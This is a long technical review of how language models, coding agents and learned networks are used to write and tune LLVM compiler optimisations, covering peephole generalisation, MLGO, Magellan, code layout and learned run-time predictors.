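Most work on a mature compiler consists of small changes, and many of them are peephole optimisations. A peephole optimisation replaces a few neighbouring instructions with more efficient ones that do the same thing. Each rule has a pattern to find, a replacement and a precondition. For example, if C is a power of two, the compiler can replace x × C with a left shift of x by log₂ C places, so x × 8 becomes a shift by three. LLVM keeps most of its peephole rules in a pass called InstCombine, which has more than 50,000 lines of C++.

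A new rule usually starts with one missed case. In one LLVM bug report, a program shifts the number 4 right by x places and keeps only the last bit. In binary 4 is 100, so the last bit is 1 only when x is 2, and the compiler can drop the shift and test whether x equals 2. A developer then has to work out which other numbers the trick works for. It works for any power of two, and a similar trick works for numbers like 15, which is 1111 in binary, so the last bit is 1 whenever x is less than 4.

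This second step, generalising, is difficult enough that developers sometimes give up. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, quote an LLVM maintainer who wrote, "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold." They built a system called LPG to do it. One of their examples starts from this replacement, where ⊕ flips the bits of one number that are 1 in the other, and & keeps only the bits that are 1 in both:

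((x ⊕ 173) & 94) ⊕ 57 → (x & 94) ⊕ 53

The new version has two operations instead of three, but it is hard to see where 53 comes from. In fact 173 & 94 = 12, and 12 ⊕ 57 = 53. The same sum works for any three constants, so the general rule is

((x ⊕ C₁) & C₂) ⊕ C₃ → (x & C₂) ⊕ C₄, where C₄ = (C₁ & C₂) ⊕ C₃.

LPG uses a language model to generalise an optimisation rule in four stages. The model first replaces the constants with symbols, then replaces fixed parts of the expression with placeholders for any value that meets a stated condition. It then removes unnecessary conditions and, last, extends the rule to numbers of other bit widths. Conventional tools check the syntax, try to prove the rule correct and estimate whether it saves time, and LPG feeds any failures back to the model.

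LPG generalised 90 of 102 real optimisations. It generalised 74 of the 81 that involve only integers, while Hydra, the best earlier tool, managed 35. Hydra tries combinations of expressions systematically and often runs out of time. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain LPG's result, because it succeeded on 54 of the 62 cases reported after the models' training data ended, and on 36 of the 40 older ones. Liao and colleagues also sent LLVM their general rule for the case that had defeated the maintainer, and the project's maintainer agreed that it was correct and general.

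A general rule still has to become working code inside InstCombine. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, tested that step in July with a benchmark called PeepholeBench. They took 19 patches that LLVM had accepted since September 2025, restored the code to its state just before each patch, and gave coding agents the original bug report and parts of LLVM's guide for contributors. Each agent had up to two hours and three separate attempts per task.

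LLVM's own tests compare the compiler's output with an expected text, so Xu and colleagues added stricter ones. They generated up to 1,000 variants of the original test programs per task, 18,673 in all. A patch counted as valid if a proof tool, Alive2, proved every rewrite correct and LLVM's timing estimator rated the new code no slower than the old. The last column of the table shows the harder test, in which the result also had to be no slower than the human developer's. Each figure is the share of tasks on which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

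| Model | Passed LLVM's tests | Valid on the variants | Also no slower than the human patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 68% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 63% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32% | 79% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32% | 68% | 26% |

On a single attempt, the last column falls to between 19% and 28%. So these agents could usually write a harmless patch, but seldom one as good as the one LLVM accepted. All four models are now out of date, and two were small, cheap versions at the time.

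The most common fault was a rule that was too narrow. For the shift example, OpenAI's Codex handled powers of two but missed numbers like 15. Such a rule misses some speedups but does no harm. Other faults were worse. One agent wrote a rule that turned (y + a) + 8148 into y + (a + 8148) without checking whether the program still needed the first sum elsewhere. An existing LLVM rule turned the expression back, the new rule changed it again, and the compiler never finished. GPT-5.4 produced at least one incorrect rewrite in five of the 19 tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in seven. Sonnet 4.6 and the human developers produced none.

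The human patches failed the validity test on 288 variants, in all but one case because the timing estimator rated the new code slower. Agents also sometimes beat the humans. One task involved adding up a list of identical values. When the list has eight single-bit values, the sum is always even, so its last bit is always 0. The human patch left a calculation in this case, while an agent's patch replaced it with the constant 0. The agent's patch failed LLVM's test because the test's expected text was different. Xu and colleagues submitted a fix to LLVM, and the project merged it.

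LPG got feedback from a proof tool at every stage, while the PeepholeBench agents were not required to use one. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but Xu and colleagues recommend building those checks into the agent's loop. That should catch most incorrect rewrites, but it would help less with rules that slow the code down or clash with existing ones. Agents also added a net 27 to 44 lines per patch, compared with 18 for people, because they tended to append a new rule where a person might have improved an old one. That habit is probably undesirable in a pass that already has 50,000 lines.

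Agents may be just as useful for finding compiler bugs. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes spending more than $10,000 in one afternoon to run agents over compiler code. The agents found hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM, many of which would make it produce wrong code. Lebar, who has worked on compilers at Google and OpenAI, called the experience one of the most unsettling of his career. These findings weaken Pike's contrast between unreliable models and reliable compilers, since people trust LLVM largely because so many have used it without trouble, not because anyone has proved it correct.

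### When a model writes the rules

The distinction between hand-written and model-written compilers is already becoming less clear. Willison (2025) describes an optimisation that the programmer Alex Gaynor contributed to LLVM with Claude's help. LLVM's policy allows such contributions and holds the person who submits them responsible. Bradbury (2026) reports in issue #662 of the newsletter *LLVM Weekly* that by September 2026 LLVM's developers were discussing whether to add an instruction file for coding agents to the project.

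"Hand-written" can describe who wrote a rule or what kind of rule it is. The second meaning mattered in chess, where a neural network beat a formula. A language model could have written a better formula for Stockfish, but it would still have been a formula. If a model writes a new inlining rule in C++, as in the Magellan project, and the rule beats LLVM's, that shows models can do a compiler engineer's job, but not that a neural network should make the decision when the compiler runs.

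| What decides when the compiler runs | Who or what produced it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | People | LLVM's inlining cost |
| Formula | Language model | Magellan's heuristics |
| Neural network | Training on compiled programs | LLVM's optional learned inliner |
| Nothing; the kernel's author has already decided | People or agents | TIRx |

Claude's C Compiler fits the second row awkwardly. No person typed it, but if Lattner is right, much of it is translated from human work. Eline adds that a production compiler is the product of a community as well as a piece of code. On that view, even if a compiler that a model wrote in a few weeks passes every test, it still lacks the years that people would have spent using it, reporting its faults and arguing over its rules.

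Agents' contributions will also make the comparison with LLVM harder to interpret. Whenever a model finds a good rule and LLVM's maintainers accept it, the baseline improves and the model's lead over LLVM shrinks. Suppose a program takes 1.00 seconds when compiled with a 2024 release of LLVM, 0.90 with a later release full of agent-written rules, and 0.88 when an agent writes the low-level code itself. The agent's code is only 2% faster than the current compiler's, but 14% faster than that of the last release people wrote almost entirely by hand. Pohl's test of Stockfish 16 with its old formula avoided this problem by keeping the hand-written version as a separate opponent. Compiler researchers could do the same by reporting results against one fixed, older release as well as the newest.

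## Learned and evolved heuristics inside LLVM

LLVM's closest equivalent to Stockfish's small network is a neural network that decides which calls to inline. It comes from Google's MLGO (machine-learning-guided optimisation) project, and anyone who builds the compiler from source can switch it on. Google has since tried another method, in which a language model writes a new inlining rule in C++ and the rule is kept or dropped based on measurements. Both methods comfortably beat LLVM's hand-written rule at reducing program size, but they improve speed much less, and the reason isn't obvious.

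### The inlining network

In *MLGO*, Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to replace the rule that LLVM uses for inlining when it optimises for size. LLVM's existing code still checks that inlining is legal and carries it out. The network doesn't change while the compiler is in use, so the same source code always compiles to the same machine code and users don't have to train anything. Trofin and colleagues rejected the simpler idea of retuning LLVM's thresholds automatically because, in their experience, values that suited one program didn't suit the next.

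At each call, LLVM passes the network 11 numbers:

| About | Inputs |
|---|---|
| The caller | Blocks of code, blocks that run only under some condition, places that use the function |
| The called function | The same three counts |
| The call | Height in the chain of calls, estimated cost of inlining, number of constant arguments |
| The whole module | Number of functions, number of calls between them |

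A module is the unit that LLVM optimises at one time, often a single source file. The estimated cost comes from the same kind of analysis that the hand-written rule uses, including the allowance for code that the compiler will remove when an argument is constant. The network therefore takes the old formula's estimate as one of its 11 inputs and learns how much weight to give it. Trofin and colleagues would have liked to describe the whole call graph, but processing it at every decision would have slowed the compiler too much.

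The network turns the 11 numbers into 40, the 40 into 20, and the 20 into a choice between inlining the call and leaving it. It has only about 1,300 learned weights, while the first layer of even the simplified chess network described earlier has nearly 200,000.

### Training on whole compilations

Nobody knows the right answer for any particular call, so there are no correct examples to copy. Trofin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Ideally, each decision would earn a reward equal to the bytes it saves:

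reward = size of caller before − size of caller after + size of the called function, if the compiler can now delete it

Suppose a caller takes up 400 bytes and grows to 450 when LLVM copies a 120-byte function into it. If other calls to that function remain, the program is 50 bytes larger. If this was the only call, the compiler deletes the original and the program is 70 bytes smaller.

LLVM can't work out this reward while it is inlining, because it produces the machine code later, after many other passes have changed the program. Trofin and colleagues therefore waited until the whole module had been through the compiler and gave all the decisions in it a single shared score. With θ for the network's weights, the basic update, known as a policy gradient, is

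θ ← θ + α · average over modules of [(R − B) · Σ ∇ log π(a | s)].

R is the number of bytes that the network's inlining saved in the module, and B is the number that LLVM's own rule saves. The sum runs over every decision a that the network made on inputs s, and α sets the step size. If the module is 50,000 bytes without inlining, 46,000 with LLVM's rule and 45,500 with the network, then R − B = 4,500 − 4,000 = 500, and the update makes all the network's decisions in that module a little more likely. If the network's version were 47,000 bytes, the update would make them less likely.

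Rewarding all the decisions in a compilation together is crude. If 280 of 300 decisions were good and 20 were bad, training rewards all 300, and the bad ones can be identified only after many more compilations. Trofin and colleagues first trained the network to imitate LLVM's existing rule so that it would not start from random choices.

They also tried evolution strategies, which don't evaluate individual decisions. The trainer makes many copies of the network, adds a little random noise to the weights of each, compiles with every copy, and moves the original weights towards the copies that produced the smallest code. This is simpler to build but needs far more compiling. The table compares the results with LLVM at -Oz on a Google search application with more than 28,000 modules.

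| | Policy gradient | Evolution strategies | Evolution strategies, deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 40, 20 | 40, 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Reduction in code size | 4.95% | 3.74% | 5.94% |
| Compilations in parallel | 100 | 488 | 488 |
| Training time | About 12 hours | About 60 hours | About 150 hours |

Training the best network took roughly 60 times as much computing as training the policy gradient one, for a saving of one more percentage point. The best network also had more layers, though only about 200 more weights than the other two, so it's hard to tell how much of its lead came from the extra layers and how much from the longer training.

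### Inside the compiler

When LLVM is built with the network switched on, a TensorFlow tool compiles the trained network into machine code, which the inliner calls like any other function. On a large module, inlining took 10% longer, mostly because LLVM had to collect the network's 11 inputs. Inlining accounts for only 10–15% of compile time, so the whole compilation took about 1% longer. By comparison, adding a network to Stockfish halved the engine's speed. The LLVM compiler itself grew by 115 KB, or 0.08%.

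Trofin and colleagues also tested the network on three other Google applications, Clang and the SPEC 2006 benchmarks, and it made them smaller by varying amounts. They tested it again after four months of changes to both the applications and LLVM, and the savings were somewhat smaller but still worthwhile. *MLGO* (Qian and Trofin, 2022), a later Google post, gives savings of 3–7% on software outside the training set, and 6.3% on the C++ part of Fuchsia, a Google operating system.

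Engineers can't read the network to find out why it made a bad choice. If it mishandles a program, Trofin and colleagues suggest adding that program to the training data and, if that fails, giving the network more inputs. An engineer who has to ship a release that day can go back to an older network or to the hand-written rule for the affected module. LLVM also sets a hard limit on how much a module may grow, in case the network makes very bad choices on unfamiliar code.

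### Register allocation

MLGO's other network replaces the hand-written heuristic that LLVM normally uses to choose which value to evict, or move to memory, when the processor runs out of registers. The choice matters because evicting a value that a loop uses 1,000 times can add 1,000 loads, compared with one load for a value the program uses once.

The aim here is speed, but Qian and Trofin didn't have to time any programs to train the network. They rewarded it for reducing extra loads and stores, which a compiler can estimate from the code and a profile of how often each part runs. On a set of Google's large datacentre applications, the network increased the number of queries handled per second by 0.3–1.5%, and the gain lasted for months after deployment.

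By October 2025 the inlining network was in use for Chrome on phones, Fuchsia and Google's Android search app, according to the slides of a talk by Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025). But LLVM uses its hand-written rules by default, so Clang has compiled most programs without either network. LLVM's page *Machine Learning* lists learned models for only these two decisions, as did an April 2026 talk, Sachdeva, VenkataKeerthy and Upadrasta's *Python Bindings for IR2Vec*. Progress has been slow for a method that worked in 2021, probably in part because building the compiler with a network inside requires extra software, which LLVM's developers are trying to remove.

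The inputs to LLVM's learned heuristics have improved more than their range of uses has grown. IR2Vec turns a piece of LLVM's IR into a list of numbers learned from a large body of code, so people no longer have to choose every feature by hand. LLVM's *Enhancing MLGO Inlining with IR2Vec Embeddings* (2025) reports that adding these numbers to the existing inputs made Google's datacentre programs up to 4% smaller than they were with the earlier network.

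### Copying the best of several policies

Training by trial and error alternates many times between compiling and updating the network, which is awkward when the two happen on different machines. Marinov, Agarwal and Trofin (2024), in *Offline Imitation Learning from Multiple Baselines with Applications to Compiler Optimization*, found a simpler way to improve on a network that already works. They compile each module with every policy they have, keep the decisions from the one that produced the smallest code, and train a new network to copy those decisions. They then add the new network to the collection and repeat the process. Each round involves between 100,000 and a million training steps, none of which requires compiling.

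The method also uses a little search. After compiling a module, it finds the call where the network's decision was least certain, reverses that decision, recompiles the module, and keeps the result if it is smaller. It then moves on to another uncertain call. The network therefore learns from choices better than its own, as AlphaGo Zero's network did, though with far less search.

Marinov and colleagues started from MLGO's evolution-strategies network and trained on a search application with about 30,000 modules. After a few rounds, the new networks produced smaller code than the original on that application and on cloud software that must fit in a fixed-size disk partition. The versions with search saved more space than those without. The method also improved on the policy gradient network for Chrome on Android, which had produced a 213 MB program.

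The method can copy only one policy per module. If one policy is better in the first half of a module and another in the second, the new network learns from whichever made the whole module smaller. Smaller modules don't guarantee a smaller program, because the compiler and linker make further changes after inlining. Marinov and colleagues also measured the finished program for Chrome, and the gains held up.

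### Why speed is harder than size

Trofin and colleagues chose size for their first project because it is easy to measure and free of noise, whereas measuring speed requires running the program, often for minutes. Size savings also roughly add up, so cutting 50 bytes from one function usually makes the program about 50 bytes smaller. Speed gains don't add up this way, because inlining that makes a function faster may also make it larger and push other code out of the instruction cache.

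*MLGOPerf* (Ashouri, Elhoushi and colleagues, 2022) tried to avoid the time spent running programs by using another network to predict their speed. The Huawei team compiled ten SPEC programs with 370,000 different sets of inlining decisions and ran them, which took about five days. They estimated the time per call of each function from its share of the program's running time and the number of calls. For example, if a program runs for 60 seconds and spends 5% of that in a function it calls a million times, each call takes about 3 microseconds. They then trained the network to predict how much faster a function would run from 20 features of its code. On programs it hadn't seen, its average error was 12.8%.

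Predictions are quick, so the team could use them as the reward for training an inlining network like MLGO's. The trained network beat -O3 by 1.8% on average on SPEC 2006 and by 2.2% on Cbench, a collection of small programs. Four of the 14 SPEC programs ran slightly slower, and half the Cbench programs gained 1.2% or less.

Some of those gains may come from inlining more, not from better inlining decisions. The code was 17.8% larger on SPEC and 12% larger on Cbench, and the paper compares the network with -O3 and MLGO's size network, but not with LLVM's old heuristic adjusted to inline more. The team also trained the inlining network on SPEC modules, so only the Cbench result tests it on new programs. In 15% of the training data, decisions that made a function faster made the whole program slower, so training sometimes rewarded bad decisions.

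*ACPO* (Ashouri, Manzoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a later Huawei system that added a network for loop unrolling. Unrolling copies the body of a loop several times so that the program spends less time checking whether to repeat it, but it makes the code longer. The network gained an average of 4% over -O3 on Polybench, a set of short numerical programs made mostly of loops. Adding the MLGOPerf inliner raised this only to 4.5%. All of these gains are over plain -O3, without profiles.

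### How Magellan evolves a rule

In January 2026, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Magellan*, described the system that the 2025 talk had previewed. It uses AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program that improves code by having a language model propose changes and keeping those that score well. The search for a new inlining rule goes like this:

1. The language model edits a marked part of a C++ file in LLVM, which answers yes or no for each call that LLVM could legally inline. The model leaves the important numbers, such as thresholds and bonuses, as settings that can change later.
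2. Magellan rebuilds the compiler with the new rule, compiles a large program, and measures its size or speed.
3. A conventional tuning program tries different values for the settings without touching the logic.
4. AlphaEvolve records the best score, picks promising rules from those it has tried, and asks the language model to change them.

Far fewer attempts are unusable when the model writes only a heuristic's logic and a tuner sets the numbers. When the model wrote everything itself, more than 65% of its attempts were unusable, compared with 13% with the tuner. The main reason is that a rule that has compiled once will still compile when its threshold changes from 25 to 30. Using the tuner, Magellan cut the size of Google's search application by more than 5% in about five hours.

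### A smaller program from 143 lines

In trying to reduce program size, Chen and colleagues started from a rule that never inlines anything. In one experiment, the language model could use only a fixed list of 38 features, an extended version of MLGO's. After a day and a half, the program was 4.27% smaller than with LLVM's hand-written rule. In another, the model could use any information LLVM had about the program. Its early results were worse because it had to find the useful information itself, but it reached a 5.23% reduction in the same time.

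The evolved rule has 143 lines, against 2,115 for LLVM's, not counting comments. It approves any function with fewer than 10 instructions, functions of up to 150 instructions with only one call, and functions under about 150 instructions that never access memory. For the rest, it compares a weighted count of instructions, in which branches and calls count triple, with a threshold that rises for each constant argument.

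The evolved rule is meant to save space, yet it inlines surprisingly readily. For a function with 40 simple arithmetic instructions, two arguments and five callers, LLVM calculates a cost of 40 × 5 − 40 = 160 for each call, far above the -Oz threshold of 5, so it inlines none of them. The evolved rule inlines all five, which should save space if later passes can remove much of the copied arithmetic. On Google's programs this approach evidently reduces size on average, though inlining some functions this way must make the code larger.

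The code also has a bonus for undefined arguments, but it can never apply because LLVM classes undefined values as constants and an earlier line catches them. Another rule adds 7 points for each argument whose type exactly matches what the function expects. Chen and colleagues present a match as a sign that the code will simplify well, but in LLVM's IR the types in a direct call always match, so the rule just adds 7 points per argument. Neither oddity does any harm, but they suggest that the search kept whatever scored well, whether or not the reasons in the comments made sense. An engineer can find such oddities in an afternoon by reading the code, but not by reading a model's 1,300 weights.

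The comparison of 143 lines with 2,115 favours Magellan, because LLVM's rule also has to optimise for speed and work on many kinds of processor. Chen and colleagues say that a rule that did all of this might not stay short.

They then compared the rule with the neural network Google was already using, trained about two years earlier with evolution strategies followed by imitation learning. On four monthly snapshots of the search application, the evolved rule saved between 5.75% and 5.95%, slightly more than the network. Across more than ten other production programs, it saved 8.79% on average, compared with 8.52% for the network. Nobody had retrained the network for the comparison, so a retrained one might well win, particularly with the newer inputs.

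In LLVM, a short formula does about as well as the network. This differs from chess, where Stockfish's old formula never came close to its network, even after three more years of work on the search around it. The gain in LLVM therefore seems to come mostly from choosing rules by measurement on large programs, and only a little from using a network. That may change if networks get richer inputs, since 11 or even 38 numbers are a limited description of a piece of code.

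### Speed, with a strong baseline

Chen and colleagues used Clang as the test program for speed. The baseline was -O3 with profile-guided optimisation and ThinLTO, which is about as good as an ordinary build gets. The tuner tried 40 sets of numbers for each rule.

Starting again from a rule that never inlines, Magellan with Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck at 2.4% slower than LLVM after 60 rounds. From the same starting point, the newer Gemini 3 Pro had only matched LLVM after 100 rounds, which took about a week. When Chen and colleagues instead started Gemini 3 Pro from the best rule the older model had found, the search finished 0.61% faster than LLVM.

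The winning rule counts one point per instruction and 13 per call, and allows 200 points plus 68 for each constant argument. It multiplies this allowance by ten if the call runs more than once for every eight runs of its caller. A call on the main path of its caller therefore gets at least 2,000 points, which is enough for almost any function. LLVM's -O3 stops at 57 instructions for an ordinary call with two arguments, and at about 600 for one that a sampled profile marks as hot. The evolved rule uses only the call's frequency relative to its caller, so a call in a function that rarely runs can also count as hot. This probably makes the compiled program a good deal larger.

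Two of the rule's ten numbers, the basic allowance of 200 and the multiplier of ten, are the highest values the tuner could choose, so a wider range might have given a better result. But the 0.61% was measured on the same program that Magellan used to select the rule, and a rule that inlines this readily might do badly on others.

Derek (2026), replying on the newsgroup comp.compilers, argued that Magellan hadn't invented anything because it only picks tuning parameters for an optimisation that compilers have had for decades. Derek also complained that the results were given to two decimal places with no error bars. The first criticism is too harsh on the size rule, which has a different structure from LLVM's, but fair on the speed rule, which is a familiar kind of formula with different numbers. The complaint about error bars is fair because the whole gain is 0.61%.

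Magellan also tried to improve register allocation by changing the order in which LLVM assigns registers, a different decision from MLGO's. On Google's search workload, the best rule it found gives every value the same priority, so LLVM handles values in the order they arrive. This rule was 0.15% slower than the hand-written formula. Chen and colleagues call this a match, which is accurate for most purposes.

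### Rearranging code across functions

*AI-PROPELLER* (Ananda, Gupta and colleagues, June 2026) reported the best results on speed so far, by applying Magellan to the order of code in the finished program. A processor runs faster when the instructions it needs next are already in its fast instruction memory, so it helps to put code that runs together close together. Google's existing tool, Propeller, uses a profile to rearrange blocks of code inside each function and move rarely used parts elsewhere, but it doesn't mix blocks from different functions.

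In Clang, for instance, one function looks up names and calls another to resolve what kind of name it has found. The two functions were 24 MB apart in an ordinary build. Propeller placed them within 25 KB of each other. The evolved version cut the larger function into pieces and placed the parts that run together within 0.2 KB of each other.

Magellan achieved this by changing three numbers and the way the tool sorts blocks. The old formula ignored forward jumps of more than 1,024 bytes, which makes sense inside one function but misses most calls between functions. The new limit is 3,059 bytes. To get clean measurements, Ananda and colleagues switched off the processor's automatic speed boosts, fixed its clock at 75% of the maximum, and ran each candidate ten times. Results varied by no more than 0.04% between runs, so ten runs of each version are enough to detect a difference of about 0.04%.

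Clang ran 1.6% faster than with the best existing layout method, even though the baseline already used profiles and ThinLTO. The rule was trained on only 100 of Clang's roughly 3,000 modules, and it also worked on two databases, LevelDB and Redis. It made no difference on Google Search until the team retuned its numbers for that program, which then gained 0.23%. This supports what Trofin and colleagues had said about tuned thresholds five years earlier. It also makes the evolved size rule look more impressive, because that rule worked on more than ten programs without changes.

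Chen and colleagues describe their rules as ready to ship, but neither paper says that Google has made them the default. Any Google Cloud customer can now run the search method, AlphaEvolve, on their own code, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026).

### Why the speed gains are small

| System | Decision | Baseline | Change in speed |
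|---|---|---|---|
| MLGO | Which value to evict from a register | LLVM's heuristic | +0.3% to +1.5% on datacentre programs |
| MLGOPerf | Inlining | -O3 | +1.8% on SPEC, +2.2% on Cbench |
| Magellan | Inlining | -O3, profiles and ThinLTO | +0.61% on Clang |
| Magellan | Order of register allocation | LLVM's heuristic | −0.15% on a search workload |
| AI-PROPELLER | Code layout | Profiles, ThinLTO and the best existing layout | +1.6% on Clang, +0.23% on Google Search |

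Part of this difference comes from the baseline. Plain -O3 estimates which calls are hot, and a network can learn to estimate this better, but a profile records which calls are hot. Much of MLGOPerf's gain over -O3 might disappear if both used a profile. In that case, Magellan's 0.61% would be the better result, even though it is smaller.

The searches have also been weak. If Chen and colleagues had stopped after the week in which Gemini 3 Pro at best matched LLVM, they could easily have concluded that LLVM's rule was as good as any, but they found a better one in the next run. That week's search used at most 100 × 40 = 4,000 measurements, far fewer than the games Stockfish's volunteers played to test one change. Compiler researchers can't make nearly as many measurements while each one requires building and running a large program, so faster and less noisy measurements could well matter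 more than a better language model.

There may also be little left to gain from some decisions. If giving every value the same priority is only 0.15% worse, the order of register allocation probably hardly matters on that workload, although a much better order may exist that neither rule comes close to. Exhaustive search has shown that better inlining could make LLVM's code several per cent smaller, which is roughly the reduction that learned rules have achieved on other programs. No comparable measurement exists for speed, so nobody knows how much of the possible gain 0.61% represents.

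The code layout experiments suggest that more speed might come from decisions that LLVM does not already make. When Ananda and colleagues let Magellan rearrange blocks only within functions, as existing tools do, Clang became about 0.6% faster, almost the same gain as from the new inlining rule. Letting Magellan move blocks between functions raised the gain to 1.6%. The compiler had not done this before because there were too many possible layouts for anyone to tune by hand. Engineers have spent decades on the decisions that LLVM already makes, and a better rule for one of those has so far made a good build around half a per cent faster.

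## Predicting run time and choosing the order of passes

Magellan had to build and run Clang to score each inlining rule for speed, whereas Stockfish's network scores tens of millions of positions a second. A compiler that could score code that quickly, without running it, could search far more widely. Researchers have trained neural networks to do this, with mixed results. In the best-known comparison, on short sequences of instructions, a hand-built simulator easily beat the neural network.

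### Why run time is hard to predict

A chess position contains everything an engine needs to score it, but a program's speed depends partly on things that aren't in its code, such as where its data is in memory when it runs. *Concorde* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) models a typical processor in which loading a value takes 4 cycles from the nearest cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, and 200 from main memory. If 1% of a loop's loads go to main memory and the rest take 4 cycles, the average is about 6 cycles. If 5% do, the average is 13.8. The same code can produce either average, depending on how much data the program has and what it did earlier, and a compiler usually has neither piece of information.

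Modern processors start each instruction as soon as its inputs are ready, whatever the order in the program. Ten additions that each need the previous result take ten cycles, while ten independent ones take three on a processor that can do four at once. So a compiler can't predict run time by adding up the times of the instructions.

Manufacturers don't publish all the details either. *uiCA* (Abel and Reineke, 2021) found by experiment that the first stage of Intel's recent chips handles at most five instructions per cycle, although several published sources give six. Run time also depends on the surrounding code. On Intel's Skylake processor, an addition and a decrement take 3.44 cycles on average when many copies of the pair are laid out in a row in memory. Inside a loop they take one cycle, even with a jump added, because the processor can reuse the decoded instructions it has stored.

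Running code to measure its run time gives the right answer but takes much longer than predicting it. In *Ithemal*, Mendis, Renda and colleagues (2018) could time only 13 instructions a second by running them, compared with 560 using a predictor. Noise makes timing even slower. To get stable results, Abel and Reineke switched off all but one of the processor's cores, timed each piece of code 100 times and discarded the highest and lowest fifths.

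### Ithemal and uiCA

Both groups worked on an easier version of the problem. They predicted how many cycles a basic block (a short run of instructions with no jumps in the middle) takes when it is repeated many times with all its data in the nearest cache.

Mendis and colleagues trained a neural network, Ithemal, on the measured run times of blocks of instructions. They collected 1.4 million different blocks, averaging six instructions each, from programs such as Clang and Firefox, and kept a fifth for testing. The network turns each instruction into a list of numbers, processes the instructions in order, and predicts one time for the whole block. It received no description of how the processor works. Its average error on three generations of Intel processor was between 7.9% and 8.9%, compared with 16.7% to 23.9% for the hand-written tools of the time, LLVM's llvm-mca and Intel's IACA.

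One example shows where the gain came from. Intel's chips have a shortcut for setting a register to zero, so 100 repetitions of an instruction that does this took 32 cycles. llvm-mca didn't model the shortcut and predicted 100 cycles, while Ithemal learned it from the measurements and predicted 35. This looked a lot like chess, where networks also learned from data what experts had left out of their rules.

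Abel and Reineke doubted that the hand-written tools were a strong baseline, and wrote a formula that fits on one line. Skylake can decode four instructions, read from memory twice and write once in each cycle, so they predicted

cycles = max(n/4, r/2, w)

for a block with n instructions, r reads and w writes. A block with eight instructions, six reads and one write gets max(2, 3, 1) = 3 cycles. On the published measurements for BHive, a standard set of more than 300,000 blocks, this formula had an average error of 17%, compared with 28% for llvm-mca.

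Abel and Reineke also found faults in the measurements. Almost 20,000 of the published times were shorter than the processor can achieve. The timings came from copies of each block laid end to end, whereas most of the hand-written tools assumed a loop. The example of the addition and decrement shows how much that difference can matter. Abel and Reineke removed unsuitable blocks, timed the rest again, and made a second version of the test with loops. They then built uiCA, which simulates the stages of an Intel processor in detail, including many undocumented features that they worked out with small test programs. The table gives average errors on Skylake.

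| Predictor | Type | Copies end to end | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| uiCA | Hand-built simulator | 0.45% | 0.38% |
| Facile | Hand-built formula | 0.69% | 1.08% |
| Ithemal | Neural network | 8.28% | 13.66% |
| llvm-mca | Hand-built simulator | 15.61% | 12.01% |
| One-line formula, adapted to each test | Hand-built formula | 17.28% | 10.03% |

A compiler mostly needs to know which of two pieces of code is faster, not exactly how long each takes. On the end-to-end test, uiCA's rank correlation with the measurements was 0.98 and Ithemal's was 0.82, so, ignoring ties, uiCA put about 99% of pairs in the right order and Ithemal about 91%.

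The comparison was somewhat unfair to Ithemal. Its training set wasn't public, so Abel and Reineke couldn't retrain it on the better measurements, and it had never trained on loops. But the old Skylake measurements differed from the new ones by only 4.4% on average. A network that reproduced the old measurements perfectly would still have had about ten times uiCA's error.

Later learned predictors don't seem to have overtaken uiCA on these blocks. *GRANITE* (2022) describes a network that is given a graph of which instructions depend on which, so it doesn't have to infer this. The hand-built formula in *Facile* (2023) calculates how fast each part of the processor could handle the block and uses the slowest as its prediction. It was much more accurate than GRANITE's published results, though its designers couldn't run GRANITE because the trained model wasn't available. Facile also removes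 Ithemal's main remaining advantage, speed. uiCA takes about 105 milliseconds per block and Ithemal about 8, but Facile is almost 100 times faster than Ithemal.

Learning still has one practical advantage. *COMET* (2023) points out that engineers have to adjust uiCA by hand for each new chip design, while Ithemal needs only new measurements, which took four or five days per processor. But uiCA can show which part of the processor is slowing a block down, whereas Ithemal gives only a predicted run time.

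The result is strong evidence that learned models don't always beat hand-written ones, but the test leaves out most of what makes run time hard to predict. Abel and Reineke removed blocks that miss the caches and blocks whose speed depends on their input, such as those with divisions. The speed of the remaining blocks depends on the processor's fixed but secret rules, most of which two determined people could work out. This fits Rezende's view that learning helps most where people can't write down what they know.

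Concorde combines the two approaches and covers whole programs, including their use of the caches. Simple hand-written models calculate how fast the program would run if each part of the processor were the only limit, and a small network learns how the limits combine. Its average error was about 2%, and on one realistic processor design it was 3.5%, against 7.8% for a network that worked from the raw instructions. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues measured these errors against a simulator rather than a real chip. Concorde also needs a recording of the program as it runs, so it suits chip designers better than compilers. *CAPSim* (2025) and *NeuroScalar* (2025) also apply deep learning to processor performance.

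### Halide's scheduler

Learned cost models have done better at comparing ways of organising a larger computation. The best example is for Halide, a programming language for image processing. A Halide programmer writes what to compute separately from the schedule, which sets the order of the work, where to keep intermediate results and how to divide the work among processor cores.

Suppose a program raises every pixel to the power 1.8, then adds the results from the rows above and below each pixel. For a 1,000 × 1,000 output, calculating all the powers first takes 1,002,000 calculations. It also stores about 4 MB of intermediate results, at four bytes each, which may not fit in the faster caches. Calculating each power when it is needed stores almost nothing but takes 2 million calculations. Working through the image in small tiles is a compromise, and there are many possible tile sizes.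 Real programs can have dozens of such steps, and the choices for one affect the others.

Adams, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Optimize Halide with Tree Search and Random Programs*, built a scheduler that searches these choices with a learned cost model. It uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partly finished schedules. At each step, the program extends every one of them in all the ways it allows, scores the results with the cost model, and keeps the best. For each step of the computation, the cost model estimates

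time = c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c₂₇t₂₇.

Experts designed the 27 terms t. One counts how many times the step reserves memory, and another estimates how many of the bytes it reads were written by a different core. A small network predicts the coefficients c, which are the time each of these things takes in that step.

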